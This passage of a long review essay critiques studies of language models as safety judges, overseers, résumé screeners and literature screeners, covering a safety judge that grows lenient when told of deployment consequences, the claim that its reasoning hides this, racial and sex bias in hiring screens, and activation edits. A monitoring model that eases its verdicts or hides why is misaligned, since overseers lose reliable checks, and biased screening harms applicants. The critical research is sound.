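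The paper's summary figures are larger than its detailed results support. Gupta and colleagues report average changes of −2.2 to −3.5 points across both collections, depending on the judge and the note, but averaging the detailed results for the two collections gives −0.3 to −2.6 points.

The paper's main statistical argument is that 58 of 72 comparisons show leniency. Each comparison covers one judge, one collection, one type of response and one note. The count includes comparisons in which nothing changed, and the detailed results give 56 instead of 58, with 46 shifts towards leniency and 10 comparisons with no change. Six of those 10 come from refusals that Qwen never labelled UNSAFE under any prompt, so it could not become more lenient. In HarmBench, 30 comparisons shifted towards leniency and three towards strictness, while in WildGuard 16 shifted towards leniency and 13 towards strictness.

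The statistical test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but they use the same judges and responses, and each result from the basic prompt appears in three comparisons. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the basic-prompt run, all three notes would seem to make it more lenient. No version added a neutral note of similar length, so some of the change may come from adding any text about safety monitoring.

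Gupta and colleagues also report that the judges' reasoning never mentions the consequences, which would make the bias hard to detect. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill produced reasoning, and they searched it for keywords instead of reading it. They found no matches in 4,560 judgments, although their detailed results list only about 3,460 for this judge. The keywords included everyday words such as "consequence," "production" and "permanently." A model assessing advice about toxic fumes or weapons should occasionally use one of those words for ordinary reasons. Finding none suggests that the search failed or that the software didn't capture the reasoning.

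All three judge models are now old, and the study included no leading commercial model. The study gives some evidence that a sentence about what will happen to the judged party can change borderline verdicts, but it doesn't establish that judges generally become lenient or that they hide the reason.

### Asking for advice instead of scrutiny

The kind of answer employers request also indicates how they will use the output. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, presented four models with statistics that were too weak to show cause and effect. In one scenario, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry.

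One version of the prompt asked the model to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships." The other asked for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a meeting. Each model answered both versions of six scenarios ten times, for 480 trials in total. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the evidence, such as another factor that could explain the result, but not if it only advised the reader to "consider carefully."

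In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical prompts and then asked each model to reconsider its judgment from the perspective of causal relationships. The last column shows how many of those revised answers were cautious:

| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
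| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The follow-up didn't name any of the problems, so the models could evidently identify them on their own. Okumura concludes that the practical setting suppresses caution that the models can express.

That conclusion is stronger than the design allows, because the academic prompt asked about causes and the practical one didn't. A manager who asks for help with a presentation is asking for different work, and a model may leave out the caveats because nobody requested them. The follow-up has the same weakness, since it also mentions causal relationships and no comparison group received a plain "please reconsider." A better test would ask the same causal question in both versions and change only the sentence about how the answer will be used.

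One scenario suggests that the practical setting isn't enough to remove caution. Its question was how a company should judge another firm's experience with AI, without presupposing that the company would adopt AI, and 34 of the 40 responses were cautious. The other five scenarios were requests for help with a proposal, a plan or an explanation, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results, and only one scenario had an open question, so the effect of open questions needs a separate test.

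Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of Opus 4.7's practical responses without seeing the model's scores, and agreed with those scores on 90% of them. All the prompts were in Japanese.

If the pattern carries over to hiring, "help me present these five candidates to the board" will produce fewer warnings about thin evidence than "what do these résumés fail to show?" An employer who wants both the presentation and the warnings can ask the second question separately. But the experiment doesn't show how useful the warnings would be. The evidence was weak in all six scenarios, so a model that criticized every piece of evidence would have scored 100%. Some cases with good evidence are needed to test whether a prompt makes a model more discerning or just more critical.

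### Ability and willingness to approve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five overseers, which are models that check another model's work before it goes forward. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's criteria or failed exactly one. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants and a handful of customer reviews, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the recommended restaurant failed a criterion, one of the reviews always revealed it.

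The experiment varied the assistant's account of its own checking. Overseers' prompts contained no account, a short summary, a detailed walk through the criteria, or a longer version in which the assistant claimed to have verified the criterion that a bad recommendation failed. In half of the tests, labels showed which restaurant each review described. The 19 tasks produced 4,551 usable judgments.

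One might expect overseers to trust a detailed account and miss more errors. Without labels on the reviews, the opposite happened:

| Account of the checking | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The overseers' accuracy dropped because they became less willing to approve anything, not because they became less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. They caught at least as many bad recommendations as before, and the extra rejections were of good ones.

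Signal detection theory, a method from research on human perception, separates the overseer's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones from its willingness to approve them. In this model, each recommendation gives the overseer some level of suspicion. These levels form a bell curve for good recommendations and another of equal width, with a higher average, for bad ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ and represents the overseer's ability. The overseer rejects everything above a certain level of suspicion, and a higher threshold means it is more willing to approve.

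With no account, the overseers rejected 39% of the good recommendations, which puts the line 0.28 standard deviations above the average for good work. With a detailed account, they rejected 60%, which puts it 0.25 below that average. The line therefore moved about half a standard deviation towards rejection. The distance between the two curves changed less, from 2.42 to 2.66.

The estimate of ability, d′, is less certain than its decimals suggest because it depends on a handful of cases. The overseers missed only about four of 285 bad recommendations without an account and none with a detailed one. The task was too easy to reveal a moderate loss of ability.

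Models also differed in how much their decisions shifted. Between no account and the longest one, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, and two other open models' rates rose by more than 20 points. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by 8 to 11 points, which could be chance. Without labels, about 60% of the wrongful rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Labels removed that uncertainty, and Qwen's rate under the longest account fell from 96% to 65%, but it still rose as the account became more detailed.

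A hospital or employer can't use a model's confidence to choose which rejections a person should review, because some models are about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Whether the stricter line is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful rejection. Chen and colleagues take 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad. With no account, the overseers miss seven bad ones and reject 195 good ones. With a detailed account, they miss none and reject 300. The detailed account is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. That threshold rises to 135 times if only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are bad, because the detailed account then avoids 1.4 misses and adds 189 wrongful rejections.

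The same calculation helps explain the results for Gupta and colleagues' judges. On HarmBench, the deployment note reduced the share of overtly harmful responses that Qwen2.5-72B labeled UNSAFE from 96% to 92%, and the share of safe responses from 10% to 7.3%. Its d′ barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.9. The judge distinguished the two kinds of response about as well as before, but its threshold for labeling a response UNSAFE was higher.

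Other research finds this pattern when the prompt changes what a model is looking for. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. They kept the code the same and varied the surrounding information, including the author's reputation, an earlier verdict, the stated consequences and the wording of the task. For example, "Verify this code meets security standards" suggests a routine check, while "identify security threats" suggests a search for problems.

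Wording about the task and consequences had the largest effect. Recall and the false positive rate changed by nearly equal amounts, while precision, the share of flagged code that was vulnerable, barely changed. When models switched their answer from "safe" to "vulnerable", they often pointed to the wrong flaw. An alarming prompt can therefore catch more vulnerable code without making the model better at finding flaws, and developers have to read more false alarms.

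A statement about earlier checks can also affect a model's ability, if it changes where the model looks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes models that searched code for security flaws using notes from a scanning tool, some of which were false. The models tended to check any note about a missing safeguard, and they usually found the safeguard, but they tended to accept a note that the safeguard was already there. The paper suggests that an assurance gives a model a reason to stop looking, but acknowledges that other explanations fit.

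Chen and colleagues' overseers weren't fooled by false assurances, possibly because the contrary evidence was one of only a few short reviews they were given. In a long program or application file, the model has to search for that evidence. An employer who writes "HR has already checked these certificates" can test the effect by planting a few false certificates and counting how many the screener catches with and without that sentence.

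## Résumé experiments that add interview slots, employer details and legal warnings

Karvonen and Marks tested three kinds of context that employers are likely to add to a hiring prompt: a description of the company, the number of people it can interview and a warning not to discriminate. The company description and the interview limit made models stricter, but most models still passed far more people than the employer could interview. Gaps between Black and White applicants and between women and men also grew, although every prompt warned against bias.

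### Adding the employer's name and culture

The researchers started with 120 real résumés of information-technology workers and set aside nine very long ones. Without changing the qualifications, they gave each remaining résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)".

The bare prompt called the model a candidate screening agent and asked for a yes or no. The realistic version added that Meta was hiring for mid-level jobs in three cities and included a long description of Meta's culture from its careers page. Neither version specified how many people Meta could interview or how bad each error would be.

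The results in this table are averages over four warnings against bias. The race gap is the pass rate of the Black versions minus that of the White versions, in percentage points, and the sex gap is the women's rate minus the men's.

| Model | Passed, bare | Passed, Meta | Race gap, bare | Race gap, Meta | Sex gap, bare | Sex gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
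| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Adding Meta's name and a description of its culture made every model stricter, by 10 to 47 points, even though these details set no cost or quota. The models may have associated Meta with a strong applicant pool. The description also gave them new reasons to reject applicants. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 listed the lack of a stated location among its concerns about an applicant.

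The stricter decisions explain some of the wider gaps. When a model passes 95% of applicants, hardly anyone is near its threshold, so a slight preference for one group changes few decisions. Comparing odds instead of percentages roughly corrects for this. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of passing a résumé were 9% higher for the Black versions than for the White ones with the bare prompt, and 50% higher with Meta's details, so the preference itself seems to have grown.

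Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible. They deleted those passages and tested the three commercial models again, but gaps of similar size remained. A description of Palantir, a data-analysis company, also led the models to favour Black and female applicants. The experiment shows that employer details can widen the gaps, but it doesn't identify which details are responsible.

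### Ten interviews and the top 10%

The selectivity instruction was a separate addition. It gave two conflicting cutoffs, ten interviews for more than 200 applications and the top 10%, and included a statement that most solid professionals would not make the cut.

The two figures differ in size and also refer to different groups. The first refers to this employer's applicants, and the second to "approximately the top 10% of IT professionals". If 60 of a famous company's 200 applicants are in the top tenth of their profession, all 60 pass under the second rule but only ten pass under the first. In a weak pool, three might pass under the second rule.

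A model that reads one résumé at a time can try to apply the second figure, because it may have learned from its training text what an exceptional computing career looks like. The first figure is a quota, so such a model can treat it only as an instruction to be strict.

To measure the instruction's effect, Karvonen and Marks added it to the Meta prompt, in a version that asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the verdict:

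| Model | Passed, no limit | Passed, with limit | Race gap, no limit | Race gap, with limit | Sex gap, no limit | Sex gap, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 62% | 2.4 | 7.8 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 47% | 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 20% | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

At these rates, an employer with 200 applicants and ten interview places would get 124 names from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94 from Gemini and 40 from GPT-4o, all more than it could interview. This doesn't prove that the models misjudged anyone, because nobody had established how many of the résumés belonged to the top tenth of the profession.

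Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in the table because its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, rejected nearly everyone given the same instruction. An employer who upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4 without changing the prompt would have gone from too many candidates to almost none. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers switched to a milder text with 20 interviews for more than 200 applications, and it passed 39%.

The employer's identity may matter as much as the limit. Mistral passed 40% of applicants when the prompt described Meta and gave no limit, but 65% when it described General Motors and included the full selectivity instruction. The study didn't test General Motors without the limit, so how much the limit reduced that figure is unknown.

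Karvonen and Marks write that the gaps disappeared when models reasoned about Meta's applicants and returned when the prompt added the limit on interviews. Gemini's results fit that description, but GPT-4o already favoured the Black versions without the limit, under all four warnings and by 3.8 points on average. Adding the limit barely changed GPT-4o's race gap but doubled its sex gap.

A gap also matters more when fewer people pass. Without the limit, GPT-4o passed men at 95% of the rate for women. With it, GPT-4o passed men at 67% of the rate for women, below the four-fifths guideline.

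### Showing the model several applicants at once

An employer could give the model all the résumés together so that it can compare them. This has its own problem, as Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described invented applicants for six jobs. In the nursing example, the prompt said that two kinds of experience mattered equally:

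| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

Adding a candidate like C made the models more likely to choose A, even though C is worse than A in both respects and so shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have also found it in human recruiters. When the researchers averaged the results over every order of presentation, it appeared for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. Warning the models about the effect didn't remove it.

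Real pools can contain such decoys by accident, for instance when a database holds old and new copies of the same person's résumé. Applicants could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse application under another name. Both models are now very old, and real applicants are much more complex than ones described by two numbers, so the size of the effect in current screeners is unknown. Scoring each application separately and ranking the scores in software avoids the problem.

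### How many pass and who passes

A change in the pass rate doesn't show whether the model moved its threshold or began ranking candidates differently. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, separated these two effects for a change in procedure. They wrote one strong, one borderline and one weak résumé for each of 200 job postings, and screened all 600 résumé-posting pairs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

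In the one-call procedure, the model read the résumé and the posting together and gave one score from the employer's perspective and another from the candidate's. An application passed if the two scores averaged at least 0.75. In the two-agent procedure, one copy of the model saw only the posting and another saw only the résumé. The first asked about the requirements and the second answered with evidence from the résumé. Fixed rules then turned their changing scores into a verdict.

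With Opus 4.7, the number of applications that passed rose only from 204 to 213, but 39 verdicts changed. The two-agent procedure dropped 15 applications that the single call had passed and added 24 others. With GPT-5.5, it dropped six strong applications and added 42 borderline ones, raising the total from 200 to 236. A more lenient threshold can't explain the dropped applications, because lowering a threshold can only add applications.

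Gao and Jiang then lowered the one-call cutoff for GPT-5.5 until both procedures passed the same number of borderline applications over three runs. The single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the two agents passed 36, but only 24 were on both lists. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, because two runs of the same procedure shared 66% to 87% of their passes, while runs of different procedures shared 35% to 43%. No other cutoff on the one-call average reproduced the two-agent list.

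Some of the applications that were only on the two-agent list did not pass consistently when the screening was repeated. In three new runs with GPT-5.5, all 24 applications that were on both lists again passed every time, but only seven of the 12 that were only on the two-agent list did. With Opus 4.7, ten of the 12 on both lists passed every time, compared with four of the eight only on the two-agent list, a difference that could be due to chance.

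The experiment doesn't show which procedure is better, because it used artificial résumés written by GPT-5.5 and no employer interviewed or hired anyone. The experiment also can't show that the dialogue caused the changes. The agents saw different documents and used a median of eight model calls per borderline case instead of one. The two-agent procedure also had stricter rules for combining scores and a preliminary filter that rejected applications with almost no matching skills.

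The same distinction applies to the interview limit in Karvonen and Marks's study. Men and women had identical résumés, so without a preference for either, women would make up half of those who pass at any threshold. Among the applicants GPT-4o passed, the share of women rose from 51% without the limit to 60% with it. A stricter threshold can magnify a small existing preference, but women's odds of passing also rose from 27% higher than men's to 63% higher. The limit therefore seems to have changed GPT-4o's preference between men and women as well as its strictness. For race, the odds of passing were 27% higher for the Black versions of the résumés without the limit and 34% higher with it, so a stricter threshold alone could explain most of that change.

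### What the warnings did

Karvonen and Marks included one of four warnings in each prompt. In the shortest, they told the model that it is illegal to discriminate by gender, race or pregnancy. In a longer one, they warned that discrimination in either direction, including in favour of disadvantaged groups, would have "negative legal ramifications" for the employer. The other two, which didn't mention the law, were an instruction to check whether a missing requirement was truly necessary for the job and a long statement of fairness principles.

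With Meta's details in the prompt, the race gap averaged over the seven models was between 6.4 and 8.5 points for every warning. No warning worked best for every model. With the short legal reminder, GPT-4o had its smallest race gap, 1.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest, 11.3 points.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested models on 116 short, machine-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and found that such warnings greatly reduced differences between groups. Karvonen and Marks took their longer legal warning from that work, and their race gaps were also small with the bare prompt.

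However, they never tested a prompt without a warning. Their data show that a warning doesn't guarantee equal treatment once the prompt describes a real employer, but not whether the warnings were useless or kept the gaps from being even larger. Running the same prompts with the warning deleted would easily settle this.

Pass rates also differed widely between the legal warnings. With Meta's details, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 59% of applicants after the short legal reminder and 82% after the instruction to question unnecessary requirements, which gives a model some reason to be lenient. But when GPT-4o had the interview limit, it was strictest after that same instruction, passing 9%, compared with 28% after the short reminder. An employer who changes the legal text at the top of a prompt should therefore recheck how many applicants pass.

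Reading the model's explanations won't reveal unequal treatment. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models that had shown significant gaps and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the 63 cases they examined where Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on a résumé when the name changed. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams on the grounds that her long experience and engineering degree outweighed the dated format. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, with the format among its stated reasons. Either explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so an auditor has to swap the names and compare the decisions.

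The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk and requires risk management, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were postponed and now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). A sentence in a prompt can't meet them, because the companies that supply and use the system must test it, keep records and let a person overrule it.

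### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks propose removing information about race and sex from the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage of processing. They ran the model on invented scenarios that differed only in the person's race, averaged the numbers for each group, and took the difference between the averages. After some rescaling, this difference gives a direction in which the internal state moves when the person's race changes. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

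During screening, they adjust the internal state v at every stage and every position in the text:

> v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the direction for race, with length 1, and v · u measures how far the state lies along it. The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The adjustment puts every applicant at that midpoint and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The same step for sex uses its own u and b.

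With Meta's details in the prompt, this edit reduced Mistral's race gap from 11.6 points to 0.6 in the opposite direction, and Gemma-3 12B's from 10.3 to 0.2. It also worked on résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B had each favoured graduates of two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over those of Georgetown and Emory by about 7.6 points. The edit removed most of this gap even though it was built from race alone, which suggests that the models were inferring race and not just responding to other differences between the colleges.

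The paper reports that the remaining gaps were always below 2.5%, but this is true only of averages over the four warnings, in which gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With one of the warnings, the edited Gemma-3 12B still passed women 5.4 percentage points more often than men.

The most important side effect for a screener is that the edit changes how many candidates pass. It raised Gemma-3 12B's pass rate from 53% to 67% with Meta's details, and from 59% to 74% with General Motors' details and the interview limit. It lowered Mistral's pass rate with Meta's details from 40% to 33%. An employer who applied the edit would need to set a new threshold. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 3.7 points.

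The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer can use it on open models but not on GPT-4o or Claude through their ordinary services.

### Later models

No published study appears to have repeated these prompts on models from 2026. Audits of newer models use other designs, and one had the same problem as the bare prompt. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested models on résumés without names or other identifying fields, and most models shortlisted every candidate. No gap between groups can appear when everyone passes, so the result is of little use for predicting what would happen with ten interview slots.

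In the same audit, the models also scored candidates from 0 to 100. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the models gave most candidates similar scores. The models could still infer a good deal about applicants' ethnic and cultural background from the remaining text.

Comparing two résumés directly avoids the problem of everyone passing. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a design for 18 models in which researchers add a social or cultural marker to an anonymous résumé and compare it with the unmarked version. The model may declare a tie, and each pair appears in both orders, so a fair model should give the marked version a win rate of 50%. These precautions matter because *Beyond the Name* found that forcing a choice and changing the order strongly affected the results of such comparisons.

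### Whether the better applicant wins

Equal pass rates don't show that a model picks the right people, and Karvonen and Marks had no independent record of who deserved an interview. Castleman and colleagues constructed résumé pairs with a known answer. They collected 186 job descriptions from a public job board and separated the required qualifications from the preferred ones. For each job, they had a model write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then made a worse version by removing one to three required qualifications, and a better one by adding one to three preferred ones.

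If a model chose at random and never abstained, it would be right half the time. This table shows how often models chose the better applicant. The ranges cover résumés written by two different models:

| Model | Résumés differ by one qualification | By three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
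| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The stronger models almost always detected large differences between applicants. Small differences matter more when interview slots are scarce, because the applicants competing for the tenth interview are likely to be closely matched.

To create pairs of equally qualified candidates, Castleman and colleagues reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added signs of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association for Black men. The right answer was to choose neither candidate. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose neither 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, but Gemma 3 12B did so only 37% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some models justified their choice with differences that didn't exist, such as "better formatting."

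A model can also score high on equal pairs by declining too often, so employers need to test it on unequal pairs too. Llama 3.3 70B correctly chose neither applicant in 96% of the equal software pairs, but it also declined to choose in 26% of the pairs where one applicant was better.

When the researchers removed the option to choose neither, models selected White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The paper also reports a reversal for software engineers, with models choosing White applicants more often than Black ones when they could choose neither. That finding is doubtful because the published race figures for software engineers are identical to the sex figures for all nine models. One set was probably copied over the other.

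The wording of the prompt affected how readily some models abstained. Gemma 3 12B abstained more often after a person rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. It chose correctly on 69% of unequal software pairs, down from 96%, and abstained correctly on 89% of equal pairs, up from 37%. Most of the other models changed much less.

Even a constructed pair of résumés can have a debatable answer. In one example, the better applicant had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models chose neither, which counted as an error. But the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience," so a recruiter who found enough experience in both résumés might have agreed with the models.

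## Tests on real literature-screening records

A systematic review collects the studies on a question and weighs them together. Reviewers search databases, often find thousands of records, and read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. To test language models on this screening step, researchers run them on the records of real reviews and compare their choices with the reviewers'. In these tests, the wording of the criteria and the rule for combining the answers changed recall much more than a sentence about what the screening was for.

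Review authors know almost the whole decision context in advance. They will read every surviving paper, so an irrelevant one costs them some time, but nobody looks again at a paper dropped at this stage. There is no fixed number of places. A prompt could therefore read:

> Decide which of these papers our team should read in full. We will read every paper you keep and won't look again at the ones you drop. Missing a relevant study is about ten times as bad for us as reading an irrelevant one. If you can't tell from the abstract whether a paper meets a criterion, keep it.

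### How accuracy hides missed studies

When relevant papers are rare, a model can classify almost every record correctly without finding a single relevant one. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd show this in *LLM4SCREENLIT* with results from Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, who tested 18 models on three health reviews. One review had about 4,500 records, 172 of them relevant. The cost column counts 10 units for each relevant study the model missed and 1 for each irrelevant paper it included.

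| Model | Relevant papers found | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers passed on | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma:7b | 0 | 172 | 0 | 96.2% | 1,720 |
| llama3-Athene:70b | 47 | 125 | 82 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| llama3.1:8b | 82 | 90 | 281 | 91.8% | 1,181 |

The most accurate model rejected every record, while the least accurate found the most studies and had the lowest cost. The least accurate model found 35 more studies than llama3-Athene:70b but also let through 199 more irrelevant papers, so it is the better of the two if missing a study is at least 5.7 times as bad as reading an irrelevant paper.

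A ratio of 10:1 may be too low for many reviews. At that ratio, accepting every paper carries a penalty of 4,329 units for the irrelevant ones, while rejecting every paper carries a penalty of 1,720, so a team should prefer an empty review to reading everything. Reading everything becomes the better option only at about 25:1. The right ratio also depends on the next step. A false positive takes about a minute to handle if a person will check the abstract again, but much longer if the team has to obtain and read the full paper. Madeyski and colleagues leave the choice of ratio to the people with a stake in the review.

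For comparing models, they recommend a weighted form of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The ordinary coefficient measures how closely a model's verdicts match the right answers, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of relevant papers passed on, FN the number of relevant papers dropped, TN the number of irrelevant papers dropped, and FP the number of irrelevant papers passed on. Both Llama models in the table score 0.29. Multiplying TP and FN by 10, which counts every relevant paper ten times, reproduces the published weighted scores of 0.48 for llama3.1:8b and 0.40 for llama3-Athene:70b.

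Readers who prefer another ratio can redo these calculations only if a paper gives all four counts. Seven of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined gave them. Madeyski and colleagues also object to leaving out records that a model fails to classify. In a real review, a person would read those records, so they should count as passed on.

### 515 prompts in four medical fields

In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tested 515 prompts on the records of four reviews, which covered a depression drug, diabetes care, ventilation of premature babies and orthodontic screws. They ran each prompt on titles and on abstracts with three open models, all of them old (two versions of Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2407), for 12,360 runs.

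The prompts varied in length, in which part of a paper they told the model to focus on, and in how much information they gave about the review. This table compares prompts that gave some of that information with prompts that gave none. F1 combines recall and precision (the share of passed papers that are relevant) into one score.

| Information in the prompt | Change in recall, in points | Change in F1, in points |
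|---|---|---|
| The papers are for a systematic review | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| The review's title | −1.6 | +5.5 |
| The review's inclusion and exclusion criteria | −4.7 | +8.1 |

The first row is the closest to a statement of decision context. It gives the purpose of the screening but not what happens to the papers that pass, and it raised recall, the share of relevant studies the models found, by 2.5 points. Using the larger Llama model instead of the smaller one raised recall by 8.2 points, and screening abstracts instead of titles raised it by 6.0.

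Adding the criteria made the models drop many more irrelevant papers, but also some relevant ones. The prompt with the highest recall, 98.8%, was "You are a world-class clinical researcher," with no screening instructions beyond the reply format. With that prompt, the models kept 91.3% of the irrelevant papers. With the best prompt by F1, which included the criteria, recall was 72.2% and the models kept 33.9% of the irrelevant papers.

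Suppose a team has 5,000 records, of which 100 are relevant:

| Prompt | Relevant papers found | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "World-class clinical researcher" only | 99 | 1 | 4,474 |
| Detailed, with criteria | 72 | 28 | 1,661 |

With the short prompt, the model finds about 27 more studies and lets through about 2,800 more irrelevant papers, or roughly 106 for each additional study. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) timed a reviewer at 1.04 minutes per record in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. At that speed, each additional study takes just under two hours to find. Many teams would accept that, but the model would save them little time, because the short prompt cuts only about seven hours from the 87 needed to read all 5,000 records.

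The two prompts differ mainly in strictness. The signal detection measure d′, which separates a screener's ability from its willingness to approve, is about 0.9 for the short prompt and 1.0 for the detailed one. In a 2020 trial that Adam and colleagues cite, single human screeners caught 86.6% of the relevant abstracts and rejected 79.2% of the irrelevant ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. The trial used different reviews, so the comparison is rough. The two prompts were the best of 515 on these same records, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

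Adam and colleagues recommend shorter, more general prompts for early screening. That advice may suit weak models, but a better model can be given the criteria and still reach high recall. Adam and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, who tuned detailed prompts for a version of GPT-4 on ten reviews and reached an average recall of 97.7% while rejecting 85.2% of the irrelevant abstracts. In the 515-prompt test, extra words raised recall only very slightly when the other features were held constant.

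Adam and colleagues report that the prompt with the highest F1 score would cut screening work by 34.5% to 37.5%. But their own formula gives 62% to 66% of records removed, which matches their estimate of 8.4 to 8.8 weeks saved.

It is unclear how well the effects carry over from one review to another. The statistical analysis let average performance differ between reviews but assumed that each instruction had the same effect in all four, so it can't show whether adding the criteria lowered recall in every review. Average F1 was 53.2% for the depression review and 27.6% overall, partly because the depression review had a larger share of relevant papers, which raises precision even when a model's judgement is no better.

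### The same criteria in five wordings

A rule such as "include studies of adults" can also be written as "exclude studies that did not include adults." Behrouzian, Meleti and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Polarity and Decision Architecture in Large Language Model–Based Abstract Screening*, tested whether such differences in wording affect screening. They took the 50 studies included in a review of a light-based treatment for gum disease and added 950 others from a similar search. Papers had to report a randomized trial, involve adults, follow patients for at least a month and concern gum disease or disease around dental implants. The researchers wrote each criterion in five logically equivalent ways.

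GPT-5.1 judged one criterion at a time, and a paper that failed any criterion was permanently excluded. In this table, the number of irrelevant papers is calculated from the published precision, and a miss again counts as ten times as bad as a false positive.

| Wording | Relevant papers kept, of 50 | Irrelevant papers kept, of 950 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 36 | 31 | 95.5% | 171 |
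| Negated predicate | 26 | 28 | 94.8% | 268 |
| Double negation | 22 | 19 | 95.3% | 299 |
| Exclusion of the opposite | 20 | 11 | 95.9% | 311 |
| Negated verb | 16 | 10 | 95.6% | 350 |

Recall fell from 72% with the positive wording to 32% with the negated verb. Accuracy barely changed, and the most accurate wording missed 30 of the 50 relevant studies. Rejecting all 1,000 papers would have been 95% accurate. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, recall ranged from 92% to 18%.

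With the negated predicate, the model kept almost as many irrelevant papers as with the positive wording but ten fewer relevant ones, so the wordings did more than make it stricter.

Most of the losses came from criteria that studies usually meet but abstracts often omit, such as the participants' age. In those cases, the model had to use its best judgement under the prompt's instructions and could not answer "uncertain." A model that treats a missing detail as a failure to meet the criterion will drop many relevant studies, and the losses compound over four steps in a row. If each step keeps 92% of the relevant papers, 72% survive all four, but only 32% survive if each step keeps 75%.

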